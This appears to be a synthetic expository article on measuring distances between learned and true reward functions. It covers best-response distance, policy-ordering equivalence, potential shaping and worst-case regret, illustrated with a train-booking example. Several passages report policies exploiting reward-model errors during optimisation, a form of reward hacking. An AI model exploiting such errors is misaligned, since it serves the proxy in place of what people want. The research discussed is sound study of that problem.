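# Distances between reward functions: matching the best action and matching the whole preference ordering

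## Reward functions, policies and the problem of comparing them

A reward function assigns a number to each outcome of an agent's actions, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and the reward function formally defines its task. In games such as chess and Go, the result of the game supplies the reward. Most tasks that people would like to give to a machine have no ready-made reward function, so researchers have developed methods that estimate one from what people do or say they prefer. This estimate is the *learned reward*, and the function that correctly represents what people want is the *true reward*. Anyone who relies on the learned reward needs to know how far it is from the true reward.

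The distance between two reward functions can mean several things. Two functions can differ in nearly every value and still lead to the same behaviour, or have nearly the same values and lead to opposite behaviour. One family of measures checks only whether the two functions share a best course of action. Another compares how they rank every possible course of action.

### Markov decision processes and policies

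The usual setting is the Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, transition dynamics, a reward function and a discount. The *transition dynamics* are the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to each next state. The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps from now by γ^t.

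Consider a program that books train journeys. It starts in the state "no ticket", and one action is to try for a seat on the direct train, which succeeds nine times in ten and earns a reward of 10. If the attempt fails, the program still has no ticket and can try again one step later. Another action is to book a slower train, which always has seats and earns a reward of 8.

A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always try for the direct train" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin between the two trains". The *expected return* of a policy is the total discounted reward that it earns on average:

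J(π) = E[ Σₜ γ^t R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

With γ = 0.9, always trying for the direct train gives J = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.9 × J, where the second term covers the one time in ten when the program has to start over. Solving for J gives about 9.89, while always booking the slower train gives 8. An *optimal policy* is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds, which here means always trying for the direct train. *Regret* is the true reward lost by following one policy instead of a better one. Always booking the slower train has a regret of about 1.89.

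Many arguments about rewards can be made with a single decision. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, call this the stateless case, where there is one state and a reward function is one number per action. If both trains are now certain to have seats and booking nothing is also an option, the rewards are 10 for the direct train, 8 for the slower one and 0 for no booking. A policy's expected return is then the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each action.

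The *policy ordering* ranks all policies by expected return. It depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards as well as on which reward is larger. Always taking the slower train earns 8, and tossing a coin between the direct train and no booking earns 5 on average, so the slower train ranks higher. If the slower train were worth 1 instead of 8, the ranking of the three options would stay the same, but the coin toss would rank above the slower train.

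### Where learned rewards come from

One source is demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning is the search for a reward function that would explain an agent's observed actions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of a service that recommends films to a user who is still finding out what they like, and they expect the problem to grow as personalised assistants have to infer what their users want. They also note that this method cannot recover the exact reward function, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Some error is therefore certain, so it is useful to ask how large it is and what kind it is.

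The other main source is comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes how this works for language models. The model writes several responses to a prompt, people rank or compare them, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which response they prefer. Training then pushes the language model, which is the policy, towards responses with a high predicted reward, usually with a penalty for moving far from where it started. The standard formula for the prediction is the Bradley–Terry model, which *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also uses. If two responses have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). This probability depends only on the difference r₁ − r₂, so rewards of 10 and 8 imply that people choose the first response about 88% of the time, and so do rewards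 of 110 and 108.

Checking a learned reward against the true one requires knowing the true reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this is normal in benchmarks but rare elsewhere. When the true reward is unknown, they suggest fitting a substitute to a large set of human data, or comparing learned rewards with each other and trusting the largest cluster because several methods reached a similar result. The second suggestion is weaker, since methods that use the same data can make the same mistake.

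A benchmark's official reward can fail to capture what people want. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods for writing reward functions automatically, includes a small rating exercise on simulated humanoid robots. Of 67 learned policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the official reward, and the raters, two of the paper's authors, judged that all 9 moved unnaturally. Hand-scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned similar amounts. A small distance from the official reward therefore doesn't establish that a reward function matches what people want.

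### Three obvious checks

A reward function over finitely many outcomes is a list of numbers, so one could compare two reward functions by their straight-line distance, or L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Skalse and colleagues reject this measure with two counterexamples. Multiplying the true reward R = (10, 8, 0) by 100 makes every policy's expected return a hundred times larger and leaves the policy ordering unchanged, but the L2 distance between R and 100R is about 1,268. The rewards 0.01R and −0.01R order all policies in opposite ways, so an agent optimising the second would book nothing, but the distance between them is only about 0.26. Changing the multipliers can make the first distance arbitrarily large and the second arbitrarily small.

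Dividing each reward function by its length before measuring the distance would fix both cases, but not the general problem, because rescaling is not the only change that preserves the policy ordering. Potential shaping, which adds a term computed from the states before and after each action, also preserves it.

A second approach is to test the learned reward on data held back from training. For reward models, the usual score is accuracy, the share of response pairs that the model ranks in the same order as the true reward. Accuracy improves on L2 by ignoring scale. But it only measures agreement on the test set's distribution of responses, and optimisation moves the policy off that distribution, towards responses with high learned reward.

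This movement can be strong under the penalised training described above. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the training as an exponential tilting of the starting policy: the optimum multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its learned reward. Suppose a bad response turns up once in ten thousand samples, the reward model overrates it by 10 points, all other responses score the same, and the penalty weight is 1. Its probability is multiplied by e¹⁰, about 22,000. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, the bad response makes up more than two thirds of the policy's output. The error would hardly have shown up in a test set drawn from the starting policy.

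Experiments support this, with some qualifications. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on their benchmark and then used each to pick the best of 16 candidate answers from a fixed language model. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the picked answers. Picking among candidates does not change the policy, so the distribution of its answers does not drift. When they trained a policy against 17 reward models with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, benchmark scores roughly predicted results only at the low end, and reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well. Results dropped sharply when the reward model was trained from a different base model than the policy or on different prompts. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) likewise reports that a mismatch in prompts can weaken the link between a reward model's accuracy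 and the regret of the resulting policy.

Which of two reward models is more accurate can depend on the test set. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on responses from the policy itself and another on responses from an existing dataset. The second was more accurate on the existing dataset (76.2% against 63.0%) but less accurate on the policy's own responses (58.7% against 66.0%).

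Some learned rewards remain useful despite drift. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model on questions with known answers, and the average learned reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy through all 100 training steps. But the experimenters could establish this only because they used an answer key to label all 25,600 responses in each run as the policy produced them. A test set collected in advance cannot establish that a reward will stay this close to the true accuracy as the policy changes.

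The third check is to use the learned reward as intended, by training a policy on it, and then score that policy with the true reward. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method. For language models, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, regard the full version as the gold standard but also as "prohibitively expensive", because every candidate reward needs its own training run. Robotics has the same problem. In one round of a search that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* documents, a language model wrote eight candidate rewards for a simulated arm that had to press a button, and each candidate required training a policy for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never succeeded.

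The worst candidate's 0% may mean that it rewarded the wrong thing, or that it rewarded the right thing in a form from which the algorithm could not learn in a million steps. The latter happens when a reward is given only for completing a task and an untrained policy almost never completes it. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises the same objection to rollouts, which is that they mix flaws in the reward with flaws in the search for a policy.

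Razin and colleagues supported this objection with a theorem and an experiment. The theorem concerns policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy in small steps towards higher reward. If a reward model gives nearly equal rewards to all the responses the policy is likely to produce, the policy learns slowly even if the model ranks them perfectly. The time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of those rewards to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum time tenfold. In the experiment, they used a strong existing reward model as the true reward and compressed its values without changing the rank of any response. The compressed reward had 100% accuracy, but policies trained on it improved far more slowly than policies trained on learned rewards that correctly ranked about two thirds or fewer of the policy's own response pairs.

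The squeezed reward may have deserved its poor rollout score, because squeezing changes the gaps between rewards and therefore the ordering of policies. That doesn't explain why the run on the true reward also fell behind a learned reward in the first couple of passes through the data. With longer training, the runs on learned rewards levelled off sooner, and their policies could get worse by exploiting errors in those rewards, so a rollout score depends on when the experimenter stops training.

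Rollouts can also make a bad reward look good. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who likes state A best, then B, then C, and an agent that has learned the order A, C, B. The agent goes to A in training and passes the test, which checks only its first choice in that one environment. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least favourite.

Computing a distance directly from two reward functions avoids the training run. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends such distances for offline evaluation where data with the true rewards exist. One still has to decide which disagreements between the two functions should count.

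### A travel assistant with two estimates

A version of the booking program with only one decision shows why that choice matters. It has three options, a true reward and two learned rewards.

| | Direct train | Slower train | No booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Estimate A | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Estimate B | 8 | 10 | 0 |

Estimate A ranks the right option first but gets the order of the others wrong, placing staying at home well above the slower train. Estimate B swaps the two trains but is right about everything else, including how bad it is to book nothing.

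Estimates A and B have the same pairwise accuracy, since each ranks two of the three pairs of options correctly. A rollout would favour A, because a program that optimises A books the direct train and earns the full 10, while a program that optimises B books the slower one. Yet most travellers would probably say that B reflects their preferences better. The best-response distance counts only the true reward lost by acting on an estimate's top choice, while distances such as STARC compare whole policy orderings, so the two kinds of distance give different answers about which estimate is closer to the truth.

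## The best-response distance

The best-response distance between the true reward and an estimate is how much true reward an agent loses by taking the option the estimate ranks highest. In the travel example, Estimate A is at distance 0, and Estimate B is at distance 2 because the slower train is worth 2 less than the direct one.

### The definition

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define the distance for a predictor that watches someone choose actions over T time steps and produces a new estimate of the reward at each step. Write R\* for the true reward, Rₜ for the estimate at step t, and aₜ for the action that Rₜ ranks first. With a single state, the distance is

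D(R\*, R₁…R_T) = max over a\* of Σₜ [ R\*(a\*) − R\*(aₜ) ]

The maximum selects the truly best action, and each term is the true reward lost at one step by taking the estimate's top action instead. Suppose the predictor produces Estimate B for the first 10 of 100 steps and Estimate A for the other 90. The distance is 10 × 2 + 90 × 0 = 20, or 0.2 per step. If the sum grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step tends to zero. Whether a predictor can achieve this depends on how the person it watches behaves. One step is enough to compare two reward functions, and the distance is then R\*(best action) − R\*(the estimate's top action).

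With many states, the predictor estimates the *action-value function* Q(s, a), which is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The best response to an estimate is the policy πₜ that takes the action with the highest estimated value in every state. The distance becomes a difference between two expected totals:

D(Q\*, Q₁…Q_T) = max over π\* of E[ Σₜ R\*(sₜ, aₜ) | π\* ] − E[ Σₜ R\*(sₜ, aₜ) | π₁…π_T ]

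The second expectation is over the states that the estimated policies themselves reach. If the estimate stays the same throughout, the formula reduces to J(π\*) − J(π̂), where π̂ is the optimal policy for the estimate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a finite episode without discounting, but the same difference can be computed with discounted returns.

Because actions affect later states, the reward lost to a mistake depends on where it happens. Suppose the direct train has a seat nine times in ten, and after a failed attempt the program can only book the slower train or give up. The best policy tries the direct train and falls back on the slower one, which earns 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8 without discounting. An estimate whose optimal policy gives up after a failed attempt is at distance 0.8. An estimate whose optimal policy gives up at the start is at distance 9.8, even if it would book the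 slower train after a failure. Both estimates have the wrong action in one of the two states. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) warns that the share of states in which a learned policy matches the optimal one can mislead, because a wrong action in a critical state can be disastrous. This share is also unreliable where a state has several optimal actions.

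### Policy loss and expected value difference

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have used close relatives of this measure since at least 2007. In that year Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separated two tasks. One is to estimate the reward for its own sake, for example to model an opponent at poker, and the other is to learn from an expert how to act. For the second task they defined the *policy loss* of a policy π as

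‖V\*(R) − V^π(R)‖

where V\*(R) lists the best achievable return from each starting state and V^π(R) lists what π earns from each. In experiments on random decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states, they plotted the policy loss of each method's learned policy next to its "reward loss", the L2 distance between the learned and true rewards.

The *expected value difference* is the difference in true return between the optimal policy for the true reward and the optimal policy for the estimated reward. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses it and cites four earlier papers for it, the oldest being *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011). Some algorithms produce a policy along with a reward, and that policy need not be optimal for that reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*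 (2021) therefore reports a separate "stochastic" expected value difference, which measures the algorithm's own policy instead of the reward function.

The term "best response" comes from game theory, where it means a strategy that does best against the other players' strategies. *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2021), which studies very large populations of interacting agents, evaluated a learned reward by its best-response policy and by the gap between that policy's expected return and the expert's under the true reward.

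These measures can give very different results because they treat starting states differently. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) takes the largest loss over all states and time steps. The estimate under which the program gives up after a failed attempt scores 8 on this measure, because the loss from the state after a failure counts in full even though the program rarely reaches it. Policy loss gives 8.8 if we add the losses from the two states. The best-response distance gives 0.8 because it weights the state after a failure by the one-in-ten chance of reaching it.

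### Which estimates are at distance zero

In the travel example, every reward function that puts the direct train first is at distance zero from the true reward. If rewards are listed in the order direct train, slower train, no booking, this includes Estimate A, (10, 0, 8), and (1, 0, 0), which gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else. (1, 0, 0) contains no information about whether the slower train is better than not booking. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use rewards of this form in their proofs because the distance depends only on the top action. With many states, an estimate is at distance zero if its optimal policy is also optimal for the true reward.

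An estimate that is numerically close to the true reward is always close in best-response distance too. If every entry of the estimate is within ε of the truth, choosing by the estimate loses at most 2ε on a single decision, because the estimated value of the best option is at most ε too low and that of the chosen option is at most ε too high. For decisions over many steps, Metelli and colleagues prove a similar bound, with a factor that grows linearly with the number of steps. Estimate B is nowhere off by more than 2, so its distance can be at most 4, and it is in fact 2. The converse does not hold, since Estimate A is off by 8 in two of its three entries but has a distance of 0.

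### Why it is not a pseudometric

A pseudometric is a distance that is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from one object to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. The best-response distance meets neither requirement, so it is not a pseudometric. The many estimates at distance zero would be allowed, because a pseudometric may be zero between different objects.

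Let C be any reward function that puts "no booking" first. The distance from the true reward to Estimate A is 0. If A is taken as the true reward, the best option is worth 10 and C's top option is worth 8, so the distance from A to C is 2. Under the actual true reward, the best option is worth 10 and C's top option is worth 0, so the distance from the true reward to C is 10. This violates the triangle inequality, which would require 10 ≤ 0 + 2.

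No constant factor can fix this. If Estimate A gave "no booking" 9.99 instead of 8, A would still be at distance 0 from the true reward and C would be at distance 0.01 from A, but an agent acting on C would still lose the full 10.

The failure matters when the true reward is unknown and evaluators compare a learned reward with a substitute, as Gleave and colleagues suggest. With a pseudometric, if the substitute were close to both the true reward and the learned reward, those two would have to be close to each other. Estimate A would be a perfect substitute by its own best-response distance, but comparing C with it would still make C look nearly harmless.

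The distance is not symmetric either. The reward C = (8, 0, 10) uses the same three numbers as the true reward. The distance from the true reward to C is 10, but if C were the truth and (10, 8, 0) the estimate, an agent would book the direct train and lose only 2. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove both failures for nearly the same measure, with the estimate written first and the true reward second. They call their measure a *premetric*, which only has to be non-negative and zero between an object and itself.

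Asymmetry is less of a defect than the failure of the triangle inequality, because the two reward functions have different roles. One determines what the agent does, and the other determines how much that behaviour is worth. The reverse direction can still be useful. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes the behaviour that is optimal for the true reward and bounds how suboptimal it can be under the candidate rewards that fit the data. On its own, this reverse loss cannot detect an uninformative candidate that gives every option the same reward, because all behaviour is optimal under that candidate and the loss is therefore zero.

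The distance also depends on the scale of the true reward. Estimate B's distance rises from 2 to 200 when the true reward is multiplied by 100, but multiplying Estimate B by 100 leaves it unchanged. A distance of 2 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the range of the true reward. One remedy is to divide by the gap between the best and worst policies, which gives 0.2 for Estimate B in any units. The triangle inequality still fails after this division, because the distance from the true reward to C is 1, which is more than the sum of the distances from the true reward to A (0) and from A to C (0.2).

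### Ties and averages

The definition assumes that the estimate has a single top action. If the estimate is constant, say (5, 5, 5), every action is a best response. The distance from the true reward is then 0, 2 or 10 depending on which action the agent takes, or 4 on average if it chooses at random. Lazzati and Metelli, like Metelli and colleagues, assume that among the policies optimal for the estimate, the agent follows the one that is worst under the true reward, which gives 10. Raising the first entry of the constant estimate from 5 to 5.001 then makes the distance jump from 10 to 0. *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* avoids ties with entropy regularisation, a bonus for random behaviour that makes the best response unique, but the agent then no longer maximises the learned reward alone.

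Constant estimates are a practical concern because a constant reward is consistent with any behaviour. Suppose the only information available is that the direct train is among the best options. The true reward and (5, 5, 5) both fit this information, but an algorithm that returns (5, 5, 5) risks a loss of 10. Returning (1, 0, 0) guarantees a loss of zero under the best-response distance, whichever fitting reward is true. Lazzati and Metelli prove that such a large improvement is impossible under a symmetric measure that obeys the triangle inequality. If two candidate rewards are a distance D apart, every reward is at least D/2 from one of them, so a careful choice can at most halve the worst-case error.

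The average of several estimates can be farther from the true reward than any of them, so the distance is not convex. For example, the estimates (10, 0, 9) and (0, 10, 9) are at distances 0 and 2 from the true reward, but their average, (5, 5, 9), puts "no booking" first and is at distance 10.

This is compatible with a theorem by Ramachandran and Amir, although the two seem to conflict. Given a probability for each possible true reward, the policy that is optimal for the average reward minimises the expected policy loss, because a policy's expected return is linear in the reward. If (10, 0, 9) and (0, 10, 9) were each the true reward with probability one half, booking nothing would be the best choice, with a loss of 1 either way, while either train would lose 5 on average. The theorem does not apply when the true reward is neither of these, as with (10, 8, 0) here, even though the best action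 under each candidate does well under that reward.

For convex distances, Abdel Sadek and colleagues average a sequence of estimates into one final estimate. For the best-response distance, they find the action that most often comes first in the estimates and return the reward that gives 1 to that action and 0 to the others. With three actions, the most frequent one came first in at least a third of the steps, so using it at every step gives a total loss at most three times the original. Picking one of the estimates at random avoids the factor of three, but the guarantee then holds only in expectation.

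### The case for the measure

The best-response distance is in units of true reward. If the true reward were in euros, a distance of 2 would mean a loss of two euros per booking, which could be compared with the cost of collecting more data. Estimate B's L2 distance of 2.83 has no such interpretation.

The distance also equals the loss that results when an agent fully optimises the estimate in the same environment, provided the estimate has no ties. It depends only on the features of the estimate that affect behaviour, so it can compare estimates of different kinds. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives this as its reason for using expected value difference, since methods may produce reward functions with different functional forms.

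Both assumptions are hard to satisfy. A computer can find the optimal policies exactly in a small environment, but in a large one experimenters have to train a policy and hope it is close to optimal, which brings back the difficulty with rollouts.

Many agents are also designed not to optimise fully. For example, a penalty may keep a language model close to where it started. A simple model of such an agent is the Boltzmann policy, which chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its reward). With β = 0.5, the agent takes the estimate's top option about 73% of the time. Acting on Estimate A, it books nothing for most of the remaining 27% and loses about 2.7 on average. Acting on Estimate B, it takes the direct train for most of that time and loses about 1.5. Estimate A now leads to the larger loss despite being at distance 0, because the agent's behaviour depends on the order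 of the options below the top. Abdel Sadek and colleagues find the distance manageable to optimise but doubt that identifying only the best action is very useful in practice.

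## What it takes to match the whole preference ordering

Estimate A gets the best action right and little else, but two reward functions can also agree to intermediate degrees. Each degree of agreement allows a different range of changes to the reward, and matching the whole policy ordering allows only a very narrow range.

### Levels of agreement

The weakest form of agreement is to share one optimal policy. Rewards are again listed in the order direct train, slower train, no booking. Every policy is optimal under the constant reward (5, 5, 5), so it shares the optimal policy "always take the direct train" with the true reward (10, 8, 0). A stronger form of agreement is to have the same set of optimal policies. Estimate A, (10, 0, 8), has the same set as the true reward, since always taking the direct train is the only optimal policy under both.

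Having the same policy ordering is a stronger condition still. With a single choice among three options, the only changes that preserve it are adding a constant to all three numbers and multiplying them all by a positive constant. Neither changes the slower train's relative position between the worst and best options. In the true reward, it lies eight tenths of the way from worst to best, so taking it for certain is as good as a gamble that gives the direct train with probability 0.8 and no booking with probability 0.2. The same is true for (5, 4, 0) and (110, 108, 100).

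A reward function also orders trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions. Two reward functions can order all single trajectories alike and still order policies differently. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) therefore compare probability distributions over trajectories. In their driving example, a safe drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash earn 4 on average, which ranks above staying parked. If a crash earned −100, the three outcomes would keep their order, but the same gamble would earn −1 on average and rank below staying parked.

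If two rewards order all such distributions the same way, they also order all policies the same way, because every policy produces one of these distributions. The converse is false because some changes to a reward affect individual trajectories but cancel out when averaged over any policy's trajectories.

Guarantees for learning methods can cover only the set of optimal policies, not the ordering of all policies. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call a model of human preferences identifiable if unlimited data from it always lead to a reward with the same set of optimal policies as the true reward. They propose that people who compare two stretches of behaviour favour the one with less regret, meaning it loses less compared with optimal actions, and they prove that this model is identifiable. They also prove that the usual model,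 in which people compare the sums of rewards, can fail to be identifiable when people answer without error, when trajectories from the same state can have different lengths, and when each stretch is a single step.

Their theorem covers people who always pick the option with less regret. In the travel example, these choices would rule out Estimate A, which makes the slower train worse than no booking, but they would fit (10, 1, 0) as well as the true reward function. If people instead make errors at rates that depend on the difference in regret, as in the Boltzmann model, those rates show how much each action loses compared with the best one. If the discount is known, these losses determine the whole policy ordering.

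### Preferences that no reward function can express

Comparing a learned reward with the true one assumes that some reward function captures what people want. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues examined this assumption for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. They considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies and an ordering of trajectories. For each, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express.

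One of their examples has the structure of a return journey in which a traveller wants to use the same train company both ways but doesn't care which. If both plans that stick to one company are optimal, they earn the same maximum total. The two plans that switch companies use the same four rewards between them, so their totals add up to twice the maximum. Neither can exceed the maximum, so both equal it, and the reward cannot make switching worse. Including the outward company in the state would solve this.

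Some inexpressible tasks are less troubling. In another example, the only acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one solely in what it does in a state that neither ever reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats a preference between policies as a preference between the distributions of outcomes they produce. These two policies produce the same distribution, so on that view nobody could prefer one to the other.

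Inexpressible tasks are also common outside hand-picked examples. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of their small test environments, most of which had four states and three actions. They used a linear program to check whether any reward made exactly the policies in each set optimal. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) enumerated the policy rankings for an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. Reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 possible rankings.

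Rewards are therefore a restricted language for preferences. A distance from the true reward can only measure errors within that language.

### Three changes that preserve the policy ordering

*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive constant. Changing the rewards from (10, 8, 0) to (5, 4, 0) halves every policy's expected return, so the policies keep their order.

*Potential shaping* adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where the potential Φ assigns a number to each state. In the version of the booking program that can try again after a failure, an attempt at the direct train succeeds nine times in ten, and γ = 0.9. Let Φ be 5 for "no ticket" and 0 once the program has booked. The reward for getting a seat on the direct train falls from 10 to 5, the reward for the slower train falls from 8 to 3, and a failed attempt now earns 0.9 ×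 5 − 5 = −0.5 instead of 0. Both policies lose exactly 5, since always trying for the direct train now earns 4.89 instead of 9.89, and always booking the slower train earns 3 instead of 8.

This happens because the added terms cancel along any trajectory:

Σₜ γ^t [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀) + [γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each state's potential enters once when the agent arrives and leaves when it moves on, and only the starting state's potential remains. The policy has no influence on where it starts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount:

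J′(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)]

The argument needs the trajectory distributions to share a common distribution of starting states. Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping can change their ordering when they don't. For example, shaping reduces a return of 8 from a state with potential 5 to 3 but leaves a return of 6 from a state with potential 0 unchanged, so their order reverses.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step is a special case of shaping if the steps go on forever, but not if the additions stop when the task ends. Suppose the booking program can also wait, which earns nothing, and a designer adds 5 to the reward at each step until it books. Waiting forever is then worth 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50, far more than any train. If the designer kept adding 5 after the program booked, every policy would gain exactly 50 and the ordering would stay the same.

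Designers use shaping to speed up learning. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of balancing a pole on a cart. An agent penalized only for a crash learns nothing from tilting until the penalty's effect spreads back to earlier states, while a potential that falls as the pole tilts gives it immediate feedback. A bad potential can slow learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of shaping depends on the agent's initial value estimates, and that shifting the potential can increase the benefit without changing the encoded preferences. Two rewards with identical policy orderings can therefore produce different results in a short training run.

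Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) introduced the third change, *S′-redistribution*, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. It alters the rewards for different next states while keeping the expected reward for each state and action the same. For example, an attempt at the direct train earns 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, which is 9 on average. Giving a reward of 9 for every attempt instead leaves every policy's expected return unchanged. The rewards for impossible transitions can take any value, since they never contribute to a return.

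The redistribution does change the ordering of trajectories. Under the original reward, succeeding at the first attempt earns 10, while failing and then booking the slower train earns 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. After the redistribution, the two trajectories earn 9 and 16.2. Shaping and scaling cannot reverse the order of two trajectories with the same starting state, because they correspond exactly to multiplying all trajectory returns by a positive constant and adding another constant, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves.

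### The equivalence theorem

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a given environment if and only if some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution turns one into the other. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state.

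Counting dimensions explains why the list is complete. Once S′-redistribution has removed the reward's dependence on the next state, a reward function is one number for each state and action, or |S| × |A| numbers. A policy's return is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. These visit counts satisfy one constraint per state, because an agent can leave a state only as often as it enters it, so they vary in only |S| × (|A| − 1) dimensions. This leaves |S| independent ways to change the reward that shift all policies' returns equally, which matches the |S| free numbers in a potential. The only other freedom is scale, because two linear functions that rank all possible visit counts the same way must increase in the same direction.

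Preserving only the set of optimal policies leaves much more freedom to change the rewards. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues describe all the changes that preserve this set. Each state can take any new value, as long as the rewards are adjusted so that the optimal actions achieve that value and every other action falls short of it, by any amount. In the travel example, the slower train and no booking can each take any reward below the direct train's.

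### One environment or all of them

Skalse and Abate's theorem holds for one environment at a time. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) had asked what a designer who knows nothing about the environment can add to a reward without changing the optimal policy. Potential shaping is always safe, and they proved that any other added reward may lead to a suboptimal policy unless the designer makes further assumptions.

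S′-redistribution fails this stricter test because it depends on the transition dynamics. If the direct train now has a seat only two times in ten, always trying for it earns 2 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 7.1 under the original reward, so the slower train, at 8, is better. Under the redistributed reward, which gives 9 per attempt, always trying earns about 32.1, because the program also receives 9 for each failure. The two rewards, which agreed completely at a 90% success rate, now disagree even about the best policy.

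Skalse and Abate show that two equivalent rewards stay equivalent under any change in the starting distribution. They also point out that dropping S′-redistribution from the list does not extend their theorem to all transition dynamics, because two rewards can order policies alike under all dynamics even if shaping and scaling cannot turn one into the other. In their counterexample, both rewards are nonzero for only one action in one state. One gives 1 if the agent then stays there and 0.5 if it moves to a second state, and the other gives the reverse. Whatever the dynamics, each policy's return under either reward is a positive multiple of the discounted number of times it takes that action. This doesn't contradict Ng and colleagues, whose condition concerns an added reward that must be safe for every original reward.

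### Worst-case regret

A reward learned from finite, noisy data will almost never match the true policy ordering exactly. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis only classifies rewards as equivalent or not, and suggest distances as the next step. A useful distance has to reflect how much harm the disagreements between the two orderings can do.

One way to measure the harm is *worst-case regret*, the most expected return under the true reward that an agent can lose by switching from a policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that does at least as well under the learned reward. If J₁ is expected return under the true reward and J₂ is expected return under the learned reward, worst-case regret is the largest value of J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) over all pairs of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁). Dividing it by the range of J₁, max J₁ − min J₁, makes it independent of the units.

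The range in the travel example is 10. If an agent can only choose one of the three options outright, the worst switch under Estimate A is from the slower train to no booking, which loses 8. The worst switch under Estimate B, (8, 10, 0), is from the direct train to the slower one, which loses 2. Mixed choices allow larger losses:

| | Policy before | Policy after | Estimated return | True return | True loss |
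|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate A | 80% direct train, 20% slower train | 100% no booking | 8 → 8 | 9.6 → 0 | 9.6 |
| Estimate B | 100% direct train | 80% slower train, 20% no booking | 8 → 8 | 10 → 6.4 | 3.6 |

Estimate A assigns a reward of 8 to booking nothing, so an agent can switch to booking nothing from any policy with an estimated return of up to 8. The policy that earns the most true reward within that limit combines the two trains. Under Estimate B, the direct train is the best starting point, and the agent can switch from it to any policy with an estimated return of at least 8. Of these, the policy with the lowest true reward books the slower train 80% of the time and nothing otherwise. In both cases the old and new policies have the same estimated return, but a tiny adjustment to the probabilities would make the new policy's estimated return strictly higher, with almost the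 same loss.

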